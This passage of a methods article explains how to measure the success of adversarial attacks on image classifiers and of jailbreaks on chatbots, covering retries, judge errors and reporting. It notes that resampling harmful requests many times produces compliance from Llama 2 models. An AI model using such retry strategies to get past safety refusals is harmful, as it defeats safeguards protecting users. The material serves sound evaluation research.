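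For a targeted attack, a useful graph plots the share of pictures classified as the target class and the share classified as any wrong class against the attack budget. If both curves come from the same attacked pictures, the gap between them at each budget is the share misclassified as an unintended class. In the 1,000-picture example, that gap is 25 percentage points among the pictures classified correctly before the attack.

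### One try or many

If each try on a picture succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in r tries is

1 − (1 − p)ʳ

An attack that succeeds on 30% of tries has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, because the probability of ten failures in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), which examines attempts to make chatbots comply with requests they should refuse, gives an example in which each try has a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success rises to about 60% in 90 tries and 98% in 400, although the chance on each try stays at 1%.

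The same paper warns that the formula can fail for adaptive attacks, which use one result to plan the next try, and that it doesn't generally work with a success rate averaged across pictures. Suppose an attack always succeeds on 30 of 100 pictures and never on the other 70. The average success rate is 30% after one try and still 30% after ten. If the average is 30% per try and the tries on each picture are independent, the rate after ten tries can be anywhere from 30% to 97%.

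Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observed this effect in chatbots. They sent 100 harmful requests to two versions of Llama 2 and collected 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random, because the successes were spread over more requests.

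They also re-examined a published comparison in which one attack had succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first figure came from picking the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second from a single response. In another test, they repeated unaltered requests 50 times and got at least one success for 83% of them. The best specialised attack in an earlier study of the same model had succeeded on 88%, though with a different method of judging success.

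Most image classifiers always give the same picture the same label, so submitting it again achieves nothing. Unless the defence is random, a new try needs a new random starting point, loss, surrogate model or photograph of the object. An attacker with white-box access can check every result in private and use only one that works, so counting the best of many tries is fair. It is less fair when the attacker must submit each try to a service that may block the account after a few failures.

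*DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions about text and pictures, reports sample-level and candidate-level success rates. The sample-level rate counts an input as a success if any altered version of it causes a wrong decision, and the candidate-level rate counts each version separately. If each input has ten versions and exactly one of them causes a wrong decision, the sample-level rate is 100% and the candidate-level rate is 10%. The candidate-level rate excludes queries that the attack made while searching, so it does not measure how many attempts a service would have received.

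### What 1,000 trials can establish

An attack that succeeds on all 1,000 pictures in a test may still fail on others. If its true failure rate is q, and the trials are independent and random, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

As with random draws around one picture, a perfect result in 1,000 random trials still allows a failure rate of up to about 0.3% at 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. It would also apply to Carlini and Wagner's 100% success on 1,000 ImageNet pictures if those were a random sample, but only for that classifier, those settings and that way of choosing targets.

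Attacks on the same picture may not be independent trials. If an experimenter attacks 100 pictures with ten targets each, and success depends entirely on the picture, the thousand attacks give only 100 independent results, and the limit on the failure rate rises to 3%. The safest approach is to treat the picture as the unit when calculating uncertainty.

The 60% targeted success rate in the example has a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 63% if it was measured on 800 independent pictures. With 100 pictures, a common number in tests of commercial services, the interval would be about 50% to 70%. Dividing by all inputs instead of only the correctly classified ones changes the rate from 60% to 63%, a difference about as large as the sampling error with 800 pictures. The difference between targeted and untargeted success is far larger.

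When two attacks run on the same pictures, their overall success rates don't show how often each succeeds where the other fails, which is useful evidence for comparing them. Suppose one attack reaches the target on 496 of 800 pictures and the other on 480. If only the first succeeds on 20 pictures and only the second on 4, equally good attacks would produce a difference this large in fewer than one in 500 tests. If those counts are instead 200 and 184, equally good attacks would produce a difference this large about 40% of the time.

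Choosing the best result after the test also inflates a success rate. If 20 universal perturbations each fool a classifier on half of all pictures, and their results are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average on a test set of 100 pictures. An experimenter can avoid this by choosing the perturbation on one set of pictures and measuring its success on another.

### The quantity, the estimate and the judge

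A confidence interval covers only the luck of the sample. To describe the other ways in which a success rate can mislead, Chouldechova and colleagues use measurement theory from the social sciences, which separates what a researcher wants to know from the procedure that produces the number. Their account has three main parts:

- The quantity wanted is a probability of success. Defining it takes an exact criterion for success, a distribution of goals that attackers might have, and the conditions of the attack, including the number of tries.
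- The estimate is the success rate that an experimenter measures on a particular set of goals.
- The judge is the person or program that decides whether each attempt succeeded, and it may depart from the criterion.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the quantities behind them and if both rates measure those quantities accurately. Comparing the best of 392 responses with a single response violates the first condition, however many requests the experimenter uses. Using a judge that makes different mistakes on different systems violates the second.

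If α is the true probability of success for a single try, the measured rate will on average be

h·α + e·(1 − α)

where h is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and e is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems for which α is 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. We get these figures if h and e are 76% and 16% for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second.

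If we know h and e, we can calculate the true rate as α = (measured rate − e)/(h − e). For the second system, this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, or 50%. Finding h and e requires a hand-checked sample for each system and each attack, not just one overall accuracy figure for the judge.

Retrying an attack gives the judge more chances to record a false success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the probability of at least one false success in r independent tries as 1 − (1 − e)ʳ, where e is the judge's error rate. With an error rate of 1% and 100 tries, an attack that never works would appear to succeed 63% of the time.

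Hussain and colleagues' results show why a control is useful. Their seven attacks had success rates from 10% to 96% on multiple-choice questions, but from 42% to 59% on a task with free-form answers that a language model judged for correctness. The attack that succeeded 10% of the time on multiple-choice questions succeeded 50% of the time on the free-form task. Free-form answers may be easier to disturb, but the judge's verdicts may also vary when nothing has changed. Running the test twice on unaltered sound would show how many "successes" occur without an attack.

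### What carries over to image classifiers

Chouldechova and colleagues cover attacks that work through prompts and settings. They write that measurement theory also helps with attacks that use a model's weights, but that such attacks need a different set-up, which the paper doesn't develop. Applying their framework to white-box attacks on image classifiers therefore extends their argument.

Chouldechova and colleagues object to ranking a chatbot's weaknesses by topic when the requests on one topic may be harder than those on another. A similar problem arises in targeted attacks on image classifiers, where each goal is an image paired with a target class. The success rate for targets close in meaning to the true class and the rate for distant targets estimate different quantities. Comparing them is useful for studying how the choice of target affects success, but not for deciding which of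 two attacks is better.

When a classifier has a fixed list of labels, a program can judge the success of a targeted attack without error, because it only has to check whether the output equals the target label t. This exact check isn't available when the attacked model answers in sentences, as chatbots do.

It also disappears if we want to measure the share of pictures the classifier gets wrong. If the attack has changed what the picture shows, the usual check counts a false success. Attacks that make larger changes probably produce more of these errors. DecisionRobust addresses a similar problem with a second, "label-consistent" rate, which counts a success only if the altered input passes a check on its label. Both rates have the same denominator, so they can be compared directly.

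An experimenter may also want to measure the share of pictures that have an adversarial example within the budget, whether or not a given attack finds it. The attack then serves as the judge. If the experimenter verifies every example, there are no false positives and e is zero, but the attack misses some attackable pictures, so h is below one. In the exact-solver tests by Tjeng and colleagues, PGD found adversarial examples for 89% of the attackable pictures on one MNIST network and 57% on another. If half of the pictures were attackable on both networks, PGD's success rates would be 44.5% and 28.5%, and the second network would look safer only because the attack worked less well on it. Gradient masking has the same effect in an extreme form.

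Using the same attack on every classifier doesn't solve this problem. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that repeating a procedure is neither sufficient nor necessary for valid measurement. For example, measuring toxic speech in English and French calls for different procedures, but both can follow one definition. Evaluators of image defences can likewise adapt the attack to each defence, as long as they keep the same budget, success condition and rule for choosing pictures.

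### A reporting procedure

The right count depends on what the experimenter wants to find out.

| Question | What counts as success | Pictures in the denominator | Targets and tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| How serious is a security threat? | Any label that serves the attacker's purpose | All pictures the attacker might use | The attacker's own targets, and as many tries as the attacker could make |
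| How well does a defence work? | Any wrong label | All test pictures, reported as robust accuracy | Several attacks and targets, keeping the worst result for each picture |
| How does a model separate its classes? | Target, other wrong class and correct class, counted separately | Pictures that start correct | Random, near and distant targets, with a fixed number of tries |

When assessing a security threat, it can be right to include pictures that the classifier already got wrong before the attack. In the example, an attacker who needs the label t benefits from all 630 pictures that end up with it, whatever their labels were before. The report should then also give the share of pictures that have a label useful to the attacker even without an attack, which is zero here.

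Robust accuracy is a better measure of a defence than attack success because it penalises ordinary errors as well as those an attack causes. Counting only targeted successes would be too lenient, unless the defence is claimed to protect only against particular wrong labels.

In a study of the model itself, the 200 pictures assigned to wrong classes other than the target may be the most interesting result. A single success rate either leaves them out or combines them with the pictures assigned to the target class, so these studies need to report all three outcomes. They can also report a semantic measure alongside the exact count.

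The procedure is then:

1. Before the test, write down the question, the success condition, the budget, the rule for choosing pictures and targets, and the number of tries.
2. Classify the unaltered pictures and store their labels.
3. For every try, store the picture, target, final label, size of the change, random seed and number of gradient steps or queries.
4. Check that failures do not come from a broken attack and, where the budget is large, ask people whether the changed pictures still show the original objects.
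5. Publish the counts for each starting and final label group, as in the table for the 1,000 pictures. Give the rate for one try and for all tries, and a curve over budgets where the attack allows it.
6. Calculate the uncertainty from the number of independent pictures. If a person or a language model judges success, report the judge's error rates for each system and attack.

The main drawback of testing every wrong class is the computation required. With 300 steps per attack, one random target for each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures takes 300,000 gradient calculations. Trying all 999 wrong classes takes about 300 million, and ten random starts for each would take about 3 billion. Sampling 100 targets at random cuts the work to about a tenth, but the sample includes a given picture's hardest target only about 10% of the time, so the result will usually understate how difficult the hardest target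 is.

A defence test can often stop early on an image, because once one attack produces a wrong label, the remaining attacks don't need to be run on it. Weak defences therefore take less computation to test than strong ones. A security test needs to cover only the targets that matter to the attacker, but it may require paid queries to a service and may have to be repeated whenever the service changes its model.

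Human checks take money and time. Measuring a judge's errors separately for five systems and four attacks would mean hand-checking 20 samples, one for each combination. Storing the individual results takes almost no space, since 1,000 pictures with ten tries each fill a table of only 10,000 rows. Other researchers can calculate any of the success rates above from that table. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough to reanalyse.
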